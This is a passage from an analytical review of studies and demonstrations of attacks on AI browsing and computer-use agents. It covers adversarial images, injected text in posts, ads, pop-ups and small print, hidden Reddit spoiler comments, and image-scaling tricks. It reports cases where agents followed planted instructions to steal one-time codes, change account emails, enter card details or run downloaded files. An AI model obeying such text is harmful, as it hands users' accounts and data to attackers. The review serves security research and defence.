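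But 20.3% is still a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on an agent that reads a social feed. The researchers built each image for the model they then attacked. All four harmless tasks also required the agent to open a terminal and write something there, such as a worklog entry, so the attacker's command needed no additional tools. Summarizing a feed doesn't require a terminal, and many agents that read feeds don't have access to one. The study didn't test any tasks of this kind, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work on them.

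In control trials, images with random changes did not reliably produce the attacker's text, and harmless pictures of the same size never did, so the effect came from the computed changes. The researchers also tested the attack image in different positions. With the image in its original position, the model produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials. With the image shifted to eight surrounding positions, the model did so in 0 of 96 trials, 12 at each position.

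This may be the most discouraging result for an attacker targeting a feed, because a post moves whenever the user scrolls or a new post arrives above it. Its position also depends on the size of the window and whether a banner is showing. Aichberger and colleagues kept their post fixed at the top while varying what came below it, so their 100% success rate on new screens doesn't show whether the attack would work if the post were half a screen lower.

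### An image that works in more than one place

The best evidence that an attacker can overcome the position problem comes from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026), which used a mock online shop that showed five products in a row. The attacker sold one of the products and controlled only its picture, which covered 6.7% of the page. The attacker didn't know which position the product would take or what the other four would be. The pixel limit was also much tighter than in the Oxford study, at 8 steps out of 255 instead of 25.

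An attacker in this situation can't compute the image for one fixed output, because the right click depends on where the product appears. Seip and Hein therefore targeted the model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input as it writes each token, which affect what it writes. They searched for pixel changes that would increase the target picture's share of visual attention, averaged over all five positions and many sets of competing products. The model then chooses a product from visual input that is, in effect, mostly the target picture.

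Across four open models, the agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time when its picture was altered and 20.7% of the time when it was not, which is about what random choice among five products would give. For comparison, the researchers ran the more direct attack, which pushes the model towards a chosen text. With the same help in handling varying positions, that attack succeeded 61.1% of the time.

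The method did less well on a mock booking site with eight listings, where the average was 50.5%, compared with 11.2% without the attack. Results ranged from 89.4% on Qwen3-VL to 25.5% on GLM-4.6V. The pictures were smaller, and the agents also had prices and ratings to consider.

Changing an agent's shopping choice is much easier than making it run a terminal command. The agent was already going to pick one of the five products, and it picked the attacker's one time in five even when the images were unaltered. The nearest equivalent on a social network would be a post designed to get into the agent's summary or recommendations, or an advertisement designed to make the agent choose its product. Seip and Hein didn't test a feed, but their result is stronger evidence for this kind of attack than the Oxford result is for hijacking a whole computer.

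Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, also let their attacker control a single region of a trusted page, such as an advertisement about 300 pixels square. They took 163 tasks from a collection of real websites and tried to make the agent choose a particular wrong action, such as clicking a button in the advertisement when the user had asked it to add a television series to a watchlist. They generated part of the altered picture with a diffusion model (the kind behind many image generators) to make it look more natural than pixel noise.

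One of the agents they tested, SeeAct, works in two stages. The model first describes the next action, and the agent then matches the description to a button or field on the page. The attack made the agent select the attacker's exact action on the exact element in 70.2% to 97.2% of trials across four open models. On OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, the success rate reached 98.5%. These results measure the actions the agents chose, which is one stage beyond the text a model outputs. But the researchers used stored screenshots, so the agents didn't carry out any actions on a website.

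These rates also depend on what the attacker knows. Dai and colleagues computed each picture for a particular page and user request, which took about an hour per picture on average. Their results should therefore be compared with the first row of the Oxford table, where the image was also tested on the exact screen and task it was made for and succeeded every time. A real advertiser would know his own picture and perhaps the page layout, but not what each visitor had asked her agent to do. The team acknowledges that success drops when the agent uses a different screen resolution.

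The researchers also tested whether people would notice the altered picture. They showed 30 participants pairs of screenshots, one with the altered picture and one with another attack, and asked which looked malicious. Participants chose the altered picture in 22 of 300 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the other attacks put visible text on the page and the remaining one covered the whole screen with noise. The researchers did not test whether someone scrolling past the picture by itself would find it odd. They acknowledge that the changes can be noticeable against a simple, light background.

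### Do the images work on models the attacker can't inspect?

All four experiments required access to the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. To attack agents that run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, an attacker has to build the image using an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model.

In a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, Schaeffer and colleagues searched for images that would jailbreak models other than those used to build the images, and mostly didn't find any. A jailbreak makes a model ignore its safety training. Aichberger and colleagues summarise the result as a failure to transfer between models, and add that Rando and colleagues met the same limit in models that combine images and text from the first layer onwards. Aichberger and colleagues' own result fits this pattern, since their images never worked on the Llama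 model they had left out when building them.

More recent work appears to contradict it. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five open models to create altered images, then tested the images on commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is much the same as a VLM.) They report that their method transfers better than earlier ones, and they show examples of commercial models describing altered images incorrectly.

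These images, though, are meant to make a model misidentify what a picture shows, not to make it write a command. The attacker starts with two pictures, say of a dog and a bus, and alters the dog picture until open models represent it internally much as they represent the bus picture. A commercial model that has learned similar representations may then describe the dog as a bus. The researchers also gave the model each picture by itself and asked for a description, whereas an agent would see the picture as a small part of a screenshot while working on something else.

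The two findings are compatible. Models trained to recognise the same kinds of objects may well represent pictures in similar ways, and a change that exploits this similarity can carry over from one model to another. The Oxford result suggests that making a model write a particular line of 33 tokens probably depends on details that differ even between closely related models. Changing a description doesn't make the agent send a message or open a terminal, but it is still a real harm to someone who relies on the agent to describe her feed, because the summary could report a picture that nobody posted.

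An attacker could try to make an agent act on a false description of a picture, as Wu and colleagues did. One version of their attack needs no access to the agent's model. It uses CLIP, a family of open models that match images with text, to alter the picture so that CLIP matches it with a flattering description. Seip and Hein tried this version in their mock shop. The agents chose the altered product 19.7% of the time, slightly less often than the unaltered one. The result covers only four open models and one kind of task, but it does not support the idea that changing how a model interprets a picture will reliably change what an agent does.

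Two of the 2026 papers measured actions on commercial models. Dai and colleagues used LLaVA, an open model, to create altered pictures, then tested them on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent chose the attacker's action in 8.4% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini. Two attacks with visible text reached only about 2% to 3% on these models, so the alterations probably had some effect. But plain written instructions in the same region did about as well or better, with a best result of 13.5% on GPT-5.4 and 12.3% on Gemini. On this evidence, altering the picture does little to improve the success rate for an attacker who can't inspect the model, though people are less likely to notice the attack.

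Seip and Hein had less success. They built a single image to work on three open models at once, then tried it on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are both small, cheap models. The agents' selection rates stayed within a few points of those for unaltered pictures. Neither paper tested the newest commercial models.

Transfer from an open model to the products that companies build on it is more worrying. A developer can fine-tune an open model such as Qwen3-VL (train it further for a particular purpose) and keep the resulting parameters private. Seip and Hein tested their altered images on four such descendants. On three of them, the success rate stayed within 2.6 percentage points of the rate on the original. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with prompts that asked the agent to reason in writing, and from 80.8% to 35.0% with prompts that asked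 only for an action.

This result suggests that an attacker may not need to prepare for the exact model an agent runs. If many agents use models derived from a few open ones, preparing for those few may be enough. It is unclear why attacks transferred between related models here but not in the Oxford study. One likely reason is that the targets differed, since a slightly weakened attack can still change a choice among five products but can't produce an exact text. The comparison is also uneven, because the Oxford team tested transfer from a mixture of related models to a base model without instruction training, while Seip and Hein tested it from each finished model to versions with further training.

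### What happens to the image when someone uploads it

Compression saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly see, and an adversarial perturbation consists of such detail. Whether these attacks could work on a real network therefore depends heavily on how the platform processes uploads, and none of the five papers tested this step:

- Aichberger and colleagues placed their images directly onto screenshots of Bluesky.
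- Liu and colleagues served theirs from their own website on GitHub Pages and from a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers.
- Dai and colleagues inserted theirs into stored screenshots.
- Seip and Hein used websites they had built themselves.
- Jia and colleagues tested image descriptions and didn't involve a social network.

*AgentHijack* comes closest, because its images passed through a live web page, a browser and a screenshot before reaching the model. But the researchers controlled the files on the server, and no platform made its own copies. They had good reason to avoid real platforms, because their ethics statement rules out attacks on third-party services or other people's data.

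Seip and Hein provide some indirect evidence on compression. They applied blurring and JPEG compression, the most common method for photographs, to their pictures, and both substantially reduced the success rate. They recovered much of the loss by accounting for compression when building the pictures, and conclude that it is unclear whether such processing would work as a practical defence. Scientific American reported that the Oxford images survived compression, but the Oxford paper accounts only for the resizing done by the agent's own software. It mentions recompression as a possible defence and leaves its effect to future research.

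An attack's success may also depend on the size at which the picture appears. A feed shows the same post larger on a desktop monitor than in a narrow window, and *MIRAGE* reports a loss of success at other resolutions. Dai and colleagues expect that an attacker could prepare for a range of common screen sizes, but they haven't shown it. On a real network, the same picture would have to work despite the platform's compression, an unknown display size, an unknown position and, in most cases, an unknown model. Each of the experiments removed at least two of these difficulties.

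## Experiments with readable instructions in posts, pictures and advertisements

An attacker can also write the instruction in words. Any agent has to read the words on a page to do its job, so the attacker needs no access to the model's parameters and can use the same payload against many models. By contrast, pixel changes computed on open models had little effect on commercial ones. Written payloads have worked on agents running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though success rates vary widely and most of the models in these studies are now old.

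People can read these instructions too, which is a drawback for the attacker. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, argue that this hardly matters if nobody watches the agent work. The agent's own user may not see the instructions, but other readers can report a public post, and moderators can search for its wording.

### A comment on a forum

The test closest to an attack on a social-media agent comes from Meta's research lab. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) used working copies of two sites where users write most of the content: a clone of GitLab, where programmers share code and discuss problems with it, and an open-source forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker could write posts and comments or open an issue on GitLab, but couldn't change the layout, create a pop-up or edit what other people had written.

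The user asked for something small, such as upvoting a post or commenting that they had had a similar experience. The test sent the agent straight to the page with the attacker's text, in which the attacker claimed that the agent had to visit another page first to finish the user's task. The attacker had 21 goals. Those on the forum included changing the email address on the user's account, deleting a post, writing an abusive comment and sending the title of the user's latest private message to the attacker's server. With two user tasks on each site and two ways of presenting the instruction, each agent faced 84 trials.

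The team measured success in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal. Separately, a program checked the site afterwards for changes such as a new email address or a missing post. Depending on the agent and its defences, 17% to 86% of attacks succeeded by the first measure and 0% to 17% by the second.

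In one fully successful attack, the user had asked an agent running GPT-4o to upvote a post. The agent followed the attacker's link to the account settings, typed a new email address and saved it. On many sites, whoever controls that address can reset the password and take over the account. In a partially successful attack, the agent opened the settings page where the attacker wanted it to make the user's profile public, then went back to the user's original request. It had lost track of which GitLab issue she wanted to comment on, and it completed neither task.

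Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence" because the agents often failed at the attacker's task for the same reasons they failed at ordinary tasks.

### Why agents start an attack and don't finish it

Once an agent starts following an instruction, its chance of completing it varies greatly between studies. The table compares Meta's results with some from *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a test that uses replicas of five popular services. The last column assumes that every completed attack is also included in the first count.

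| Study | Agent's model | Began | Goal reached | Share of begun attacks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues, both sites | GPT-4o | 42.9% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Evtimov and colleagues, both sites | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.6% | 3.6% | 7% |
| Evtimov and colleagues, both sites | o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |
| Cao and colleagues, news site | GPT-4o | 94.7% | 49.1% | 52% |
| Cao and colleagues, news site | GPT-5 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 96% |
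| Cao and colleagues, chat | GPT-5 | 80.0% | 76.7% | 96% |

Agents in the Meta study had low completion rates on the attacker's tasks partly because these were harder than the user's tasks. Most required several correct actions in a row, often in an unfamiliar settings menu. The team had picked user tasks that agents could easily do, and the GPT-4o agent in the table completed 69% of them even under attack. Without any attack, that agent completed only 14% of a standard set of tasks for the same two sites.

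The success of an attack also depends on whether the agent keeps a record of earlier pages. The software around GPT-4o kept none, so an instruction written in a post disappeared from the model's input as soon as the agent left that page. The team therefore tried a second version that put the instruction in the address of a link. OpenAI's o1 ran in different software that kept a few past pages, which may explain part of its higher completion rate. But GPT-4o-mini ran in the same kind of software as o1 and began to follow 54% of the attacks without finishing any, so the model's ability must matter too.

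The version that diverted more agents was often worse at achieving the attacker's goal. When the instruction was in the link, Claude Sonnet 3.7 began to follow 81% of attacks and completed none. When the post stated the instruction openly, it began to follow 26% and completed 7%. The paper suggests that Claude, which worked from screenshots, couldn't always see the full address. I suspect the 81% also somewhat overstates how often the agent was hijacked. The link claimed to lead to the function the user wanted, so an agent could click on it while still trying to do the user's task, and the judge's instructions treat such a click as a hijack.

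Cao and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They built 306 test pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The payload appeared in a pop-up on the first three and in an incoming message on the other two. Many of the attacker's goals involved finding a private document and uploading it, a kind of task these agents can do. Three language models read the record of each trial and voted on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

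The gap therefore depends on how hard the attacker's goal is for the agent to achieve. On the news site, GPT-4o and GPT-5 began nearly all the attacks, but GPT-5 completed almost twice as many as GPT-4o. On the hotel site, however, the two models completed the same share.

An incomplete attack can also do damage. If the attacker wants an agent to upload a file and then delete it, and the agent only uploads it, Cao and colleagues count the attack as unfinished, although the attacker has the file. The completion rate can therefore understate the harm. The rate of begun attacks overstates it because it includes agents that clicked on something and then returned to work.

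Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish between the two. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), which proposes a defence against deceptive web pages, cites the Meta study as showing attack success rates between 16% and 86%. A reader would think that up to 86% of attacks achieved their purpose, when the highest figure for that was 17%.

Checking the outcome is harder when an attack starts on a website and ends on the user's own computer. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) describes a test environment for such attacks that connects isolated copies of web platforms to OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks on a simulated desktop. The experimenters choose where to put the payload and set the computer's starting state, and software then checks whether the agent has carried out the harmful task. This is stronger evidence than a language model's judgment of the agent's record, because the software checks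 the result directly, such as whether a file has been deleted.

### Summarising compared with replying

An agent may be easier to hijack if the attacker's request resembles what the user has asked for. Cao and colleagues tested this on their email replica with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the malicious task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to her emails, compared with 16.7% when she had asked only for a summary. An extra message may stand out less when the agent is already writing others.

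People who use agents only to summarise their feeds may still be at risk. On the BBC replica, the user's task was also a summary, and all six models in the browser-only tests attempted at least 94.7% of the attacks. The payload there was a pop-up instead of one email among many. Perhaps the agents treated it as something they had to deal with before they could read the news, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

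On the same site, Claude Sonnet 3.7 attempted 19.4% of the attacks and Claude Sonnet 3.5 attempted 1.1% when run in Anthropic's own computer-use software. Cao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between these computer-use agents and the other agents to Anthropic's defences. That is plausible, but the computer-use agents faced different test cases because they had access to local files and commands, so the comparison can't show how much the defences contributed.

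Of the five, the chat replica is probably the most like a social network, since the payload arrives as a message from another person. It also has the least data, with only 23 of the 306 cases, split between the two kinds of agent. Attempt rates there ranged from 23.3% for Sonnet 3.7 in the browser-only software to 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Cao and colleagues also compared payloads in the agent's first screenshot with payloads that appeared later, for instance in the last email of the inbox. Both often worked, though Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the later ones and Sonnet 3.7 to the earlier ones. Written instructions have an advantage over altered pixels because their meaning doesn't depend on their position. In one experiment, altered pixels stopped working altogether when the image moved to a different part of the screen.

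### Pop-ups and advertisements

Zhang and colleagues drew pop-ups onto the screens of agents running five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the agents clicked on them in 86% of the steps at which a pop-up was present, one of the highest averages in this literature. The software ignored these clicks and let the agents carry on, so the experiment shows how easily agents can be led to click but doesn't test what would happen afterward.

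That experiment helped the attacker considerably by putting a summary of the user's request in the pop-up's heading and the exact point to click in its text. When the team replaced the summary with a guess based on the screen's contents, the rate fell from 93% to 54% for desktop agents that saw only a screenshot. For agents that also received a text list of the page's elements, it fell from 92% to 34% on the desktop and from 62% to 8% on websites.

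The paper's conclusion that the attacker hardly needs to know the pop-up's position holds for agents with a list of elements. For screenshot agents, however, the rate dropped to 11% when the pop-up asked for a click without giving coordinates, presumably because GPT-4 Turbo, the model in that test, was bad at locating things on a screen. Blank pop-ups attracted clicks on less than 4% of steps, so the words caused the effect.

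An attack that rarely works at any one step can still succeed over a long task. In one test, the researchers added a warning to every step and then reworded the attack. The agent clicked on the pop-up in only 10% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks, and a single click could be enough if it led to a malicious site. An agent working through a long feed makes a decision at every post, which gives an attacker many chances.

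An advertiser on a real network would know much less than Zhang's attacker. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the user's request and can supply only text, pictures and a link. The researchers copied the formats of Google's advertising service and used their own server to insert advertisements into the pages of VisualWebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. Given both the page text and a screenshot, an agent running GPT-4o clicked on the advertisement in 93.5% of trials, and one running Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 66.7%.

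Whether the agents clicked depended heavily on the advertisement's wording. Neither agent ever clicked on an ordinary coffee advertisement or on one that bluntly ordered it to drop its previous instructions. GPT-4o clicked on a fake virus warning in 21% of trials, and Claude did so in 1%. The successful advertisement claimed to be blocking content that the agent needed and offered a way to unblock it, so clicking could appear to serve the user's task. An agent's refusal of crude commands is therefore weak evidence that it will resist plausible ones.

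The attack also worked with banners, which GPT-4o clicked in 77% of trials, and sidebar advertisements, which it clicked in 81%, compared with 94% for a pop-up. These formats are closer to a promoted post, although nobody tested one in a feed. Size had a larger effect than format. Halving the pop-up's share of the screen from 8% to 4% cut the rate from 94% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues had seen only a small drop when they halved the size of their pop-ups, possibly because those pop-ups mentioned the user's actual request.

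Wang and colleagues also counted a click as success. They reason that the click opens a page the attacker fully controls, where misleading the agent further should be relatively easy. That may be true, but in the Meta results many attacks failed between the first wrong click and the final goal. In the advertising experiment, the agents usually recovered from the click. The GPT-4o agent completed 45.8% of its tasks with the advertisement present and 44.9% without it. The team served the advertisements from its own server, so no advertising company could reject them.

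### Small print, and how people compare

Instructions can also appear in text that people see but don't read. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as booking a flight or contacting a government office, and modified each page in six ways. In the small-print version, a privacy policy popped up before the task was finished. Its text included a command and an official-sounding reason for collecting private data. The attack succeeded if the agent obeyed, for example by opening a phishing page and entering information that the task didn't require.

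Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 74% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 72%, GPT-4o in 67%, Llama 3.3 in 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 41%. OpenAI's Operator, the only commercial agent in the study, did so in 18%. All of them had instructions to protect the user's privacy. Because success required the agent to act on the command, these rates are closer to Meta's second measure than to its first. The paper doesn't report how many other agents began to obey but then stopped.

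Operator's low rate is partly due to the same incompetence that Meta's team described. It finished only 49% of the user's tasks on these pages, while GPT-4o finished 97%, and an agent that often fails to finish ordinary tasks will also fail to finish some attacks.

The researchers gave the same pages to 39 people, each playing a fictional person with made-up data. According to the paper, 38 accepted the malicious policy, but its results table lists a lower success rate for the attack, 89.7%, or 35 people. The table's figure is probably lower because people counted as victims only if they accepted the policy and also entered inappropriate private information. The human figures need some caution in any case, because the share of people who fell for another attack, a subscription switched on by default, is 77% in the table and 36% in the text.

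People appear to have done worse than any of the agents, but for a different reason. The agents read the buried command and carried it out, whereas the people presumably accepted the policy without reading it, as they would anywhere else, and then filled in too much of the form. Chen and colleagues conclude that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent such failures. That seems right for a user who is supposed to spot the command in the policy, but the result is weaker evidence on whether she would notice her agent opening a strange website and typing in her insurance number.

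The attack also assumes an adversary who controls the site's privacy pop-up, which someone writing a post does not. Chen and colleagues include reviews and forum posts in their threat model, but the small-print test didn't use them. The closest equivalent on a social network would be a long post that people stop reading after the second line but the agent reads to the end.

### The same words as text and as a picture

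These studies don't settle whether an instruction works better as page text or inside a picture. None of them gave the same agent the same words first only as text and then only as an image, though three came close. The answer matters because a platform that scans only the text of posts will miss an instruction inside a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues gave some agents the words of the pop-up twice, in the picture and in its text description (the label web pages attach to images for people who can't see them). When they left the description empty, the click rate fell from 92% to 68% on desktop tasks and from 62% to 43% on websites, so many attacks still succeeded with only the words in the picture.

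Results for the fake virus warning in the same study suggest that models may treat text and pictures differently. On desktop tasks, GPT-4 Turbo agents that saw the warning only in the screenshot clicked it in 90% of steps, compared with 58% for agents that also received it as text. The researchers suspect that safety training on text had taught the model to distrust the phrase in written input. If so, a picture might get past training that would stop the same sentence in a comment. However, the two groups of agents also located things on the screen differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

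Wang and colleagues kept the advertisement the same and changed what the agent could see of the page:

| Model | Page text only | Page text and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31.5% | 67.1% |

Adding the screenshot made every model click more often, probably because a pop-up stands out in a picture but is just another line in a list of page elements. In a second set of tests, on OSWorld, the researchers started with the screenshot and added the page text, with mixed results. On web tasks, for instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 36% to 45% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 42% to 41%.

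The Meta study made the same kind of comparison with GPT-4o. The agent began to follow 27 of 84 attacks and completed one when given only the page text. When it was also given a labelled screenshot, it began to follow 36 and completed three. The difference in completed attacks is too small to support a conclusion.

In both studies, the payload was ordinary page text that also appeared in the screenshot. An instruction inside an uploaded photograph would not appear in the page text. The pop-up results suggest that, without the text copy, an attack would lose some, but far from all, of its effectiveness against an agent that looks at images.

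### How far the scores still apply

Nearly all of these results are for older models. The pop-up study used models from 2024, and the newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025. In the most recent comparable test, Dai and colleagues used written instructions as a baseline for their altered pictures, and the instructions seldom worked on GPT-5.4. Developers report even lower success rates in their own tests of their latest models. The studies used different tasks and wordings, so their results don't establish a trend, but the attacks that deceived GPT-4o in more than nine trials out of ten would probably succeed much less often on today's models.

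Newer models are also better at completing the tasks they start, which helps attackers. In Meta's test, o1 began 86% of the attacks and completed 17%. A newer agent that began only 17% but finished them all would complete just as many.

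## Demonstrations against released products

Most experiments so far used copied websites, stored screenshots or agents that the researchers built themselves. Security companies and a few academic teams have also attacked products that anyone could install, using working accounts on real services. They usually publish a description and a video, but rarely a success rate. But their demonstrations show a complete attack on a real product, from the attacker's text to the stolen data.

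### A hidden comment on Reddit

The best-documented case involving social-media content is an attack on Comet, a web browser that the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2025. An assistant in Comet's sidebar can read the open page, open other pages, click and type. It works inside the user's browser, so it is logged in to the same sites as the user.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how they attacked the Comet browser for Brave, a rival browser company. They put instructions in a Reddit comment and marked them as a spoiler, which hides the text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed the hidden text to its model along with the rest of the page.

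In the demonstration, the user opened the post and clicked a button for a summary. She did nothing after that. The assistant followed the comment's instructions:

1. It opened her Perplexity account page and read her email address.
2. It began a new login to Perplexity with that address, which made Perplexity email her a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, and read the code.
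4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then log in to the user's Perplexity account. He didn't need a server, because he used the Reddit thread both to deliver the instructions and to collect the stolen data. The one-time code gave no protection because it only proves that whoever is logging in can read the user's email, and the assistant could read that email for the attacker.

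The demonstration took over one Perplexity account, which is of limited value to an attacker. Chaikin and Sahib argue that an attacker could use the same access to reach banks, company systems and cloud storage. The assistant could have opened those sites, but Chaikin and Sahib didn't demonstrate a theft from a bank, and many banks require a further check before they send money.

### Why the same-origin policy did not help

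Browsers isolate websites from each other with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol, host name and port, so Reddit and Gmail have different origins. A script on a Reddit page can change that page, but the browser won't let it read the contents of a Gmail tab. Without this rule, any website could read a visitor's email while she was logged in to it.

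In the Comet attack, the assistant opened Gmail with the user's login, read a code in her inbox and posted it in a reply on Reddit, using both sites as she would. The code passed between the sites through the model's input, which contained text from both, and no script from Reddit tried to read Gmail. The same-origin policy doesn't apply to the model's input. People also carry information between sites when they read a code in one tab and type it into another. Browsers are designed to allow this on the assumption that the person has decided to do it.

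Chaikin and Sahib call the policy "effectively useless" here. That is right for the assistant, though the policy still stops ordinary malicious scripts.

### Fixed, retested and fixed again

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete the next day. A test on August 13 suggested that a further fix had worked, and Brave published its account on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Brave's post doesn't mention any later test showing that the problem was fixed.

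Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the flaw, working directly with Brave, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Perplexity's and Brave's accounts are compatible if Perplexity meant the exact attack in the video and Brave meant variations on it.

In late August, the security company LayerX told Perplexity about a one-click attack in which a tampered link could make Comet send out a user's emails and calendar data. Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the report as not applicable. By October 22, Perplexity's security team was calling malicious prompt injection an unsolved problem across the industry.

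Brave had a commercial interest in the result. It found the flaw while comparing rival browsing agents with the one it was building, and in the same post it advised browsers to ask users before sensitive actions and promised "robust security guardrails" in its own product. That interest is little reason to doubt that the attack worked, because Perplexity accepted the report and changed its software. It is more reason for caution about Brave's broader judgements, such as its later statement that agentic browsing will remain "inherently dangerous" until the whole category improves.

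Perplexity already knew about this type of attack. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a test that Perplexity commissioned from the security consultancy in April 2025, before releasing its Comet browser. The testers built five attacks that copied a user's Gmail messages to their server when the user asked for a summary of a page the testers controlled. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the same account that the work helped the company close these gaps before launch. Comet came out on July 9, and Brave reported its own attack sixteen days later. That attack also began with a request for a summary and reached Gmail, but its instructions were on Reddit instead of the attacker's site. Perplexity had probably blocked the routes the testers found without fixing the underlying weakness.

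### What the person sees and what the model receives

The spoiler tag worked because the user and the model received different versions of the same page. Two other demonstrations from 2025 showed that images can create a similar difference.

Comet lets users take a screenshot of a website and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on October 21, 2025, Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in an image by writing them in a colour that barely stood out from the background. Software works with pixel values, so it can detect text with too little contrast for people to notice. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question, and the assistant followed the instructions. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used text-recognition software, but they couldn't check because its code isn't public.

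The user had to take the screenshot herself, so the attack is at most zero-click in the broad sense. A computer-use agent takes its own screenshots at every step, so an attacker would not need the user to take one, but Brave didn't test such an agent.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes images containing an instruction that becomes readable only after the product shrinks them. Close inspection of the original image would not reveal the instruction, whereas a person could have found the words in Brave's image that way.

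Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. If a product reduces a picture's width from 4,000 pixels to 1,000, and its height in proportion, each pixel in the small picture replaces 16 in the original. The simplest method keeps one of the 16 and discards the rest. An attacker who changes only the pixels that the software keeps can therefore determine the whole small picture while leaving 15/16 of the large one untouched. Other methods average neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can exploit them in a similar way.

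In the most complete demonstration, the user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The shrunken version of the picture contained an instruction, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that links applications. The theft also depended on Zapier's default configuration, which the testers had used and which approved every action without asking the user.

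Trail of Bits also got such images to work on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image while the model processed the small one.

These images, like adversarial perturbations, depend on changes to individual pixels. But the model reads ordinary words, so the attacker doesn't need its parameters. The attacker does need to know how the product shrinks pictures, and Trail of Bits had to work this out separately for each product by feeding it test patterns. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that the underlying trick is older than today's chatbots. Trail of Bits applied it to current products. The abstract of a later talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*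 (2025), extends the idea to audio conversion and other processing done before the model receives its input.

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded the image. Trail of Bits didn't test an image in a social-media feed, where processing by the platform or scaling by the browser could ruin changes that an attacker had calculated for one particular reduction in size. An agent that downloaded the original file would avoid the browser's scaling but not the platform's processing.

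If such a picture did survive on a social network, moderators would have trouble finding it. They can uncover a spoiler or raise the contrast of an image, but to find text that appears only after shrinking, they would have to shrink the picture the same way the targeted product does, and products shrink images differently.

### Reddit posts about a refrigerator that didn't exist

*Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier academic study, reports how many attempts its attacks took, which Brave and Trail of Bits do not. Its attacker also started from Reddit. The study tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a whole computer, and MultiOn, a commercial web agent.

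The team invented a luxury German refrigerator with AI features, built a website for it and wrote Reddit posts that sent agents there. They chose an obscure product so that real shoppers wouldn't come across the posts. The posts contained little more than a link and a claim that the agent had to visit it to fulfil the user's request. The harmful instructions were on the website, where Reddit's moderators wouldn't see them.

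In all 10 trials where Anthropic's agent reached the website through a Reddit post, it entered the credit card number and address that the researchers had given it. It did so in none of the 10 trials where they gave it the website's URL directly.

In another test, the posts sent the agent to a deliberately suspicious website offering a supposed VPN program. The agent downloaded and ran the file in 10 of 10 trials. In the last set of trials, it logged in to the user's Gmail account and sent her parent a request for money or card details, also in 10 of 10 trials. MultiOn went offline before the team started counting, so there are no comparable figures for it. In earlier trials, MultiOn had leaked private data and opened an untrustworthy PDF.

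Ten successes out of ten is a small sample, and by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be as low as 74%. These rates also apply only to agents that have already reached the Reddit post, because Li and colleagues started the counted trials there. They did check that the full route from a search to the website could work, but an agent looking for an ordinary refrigerator could have chosen from thousands of other pages.

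The test setup was also somewhat artificial. Anthropic's agent didn't let users log in to Gmail beforehand, so the researchers put the password in its standing instructions. They also put the card details there. A user who kept such information elsewhere would have been less exposed, although in Comet, Brave's attacker could use the user's existing logins instead.

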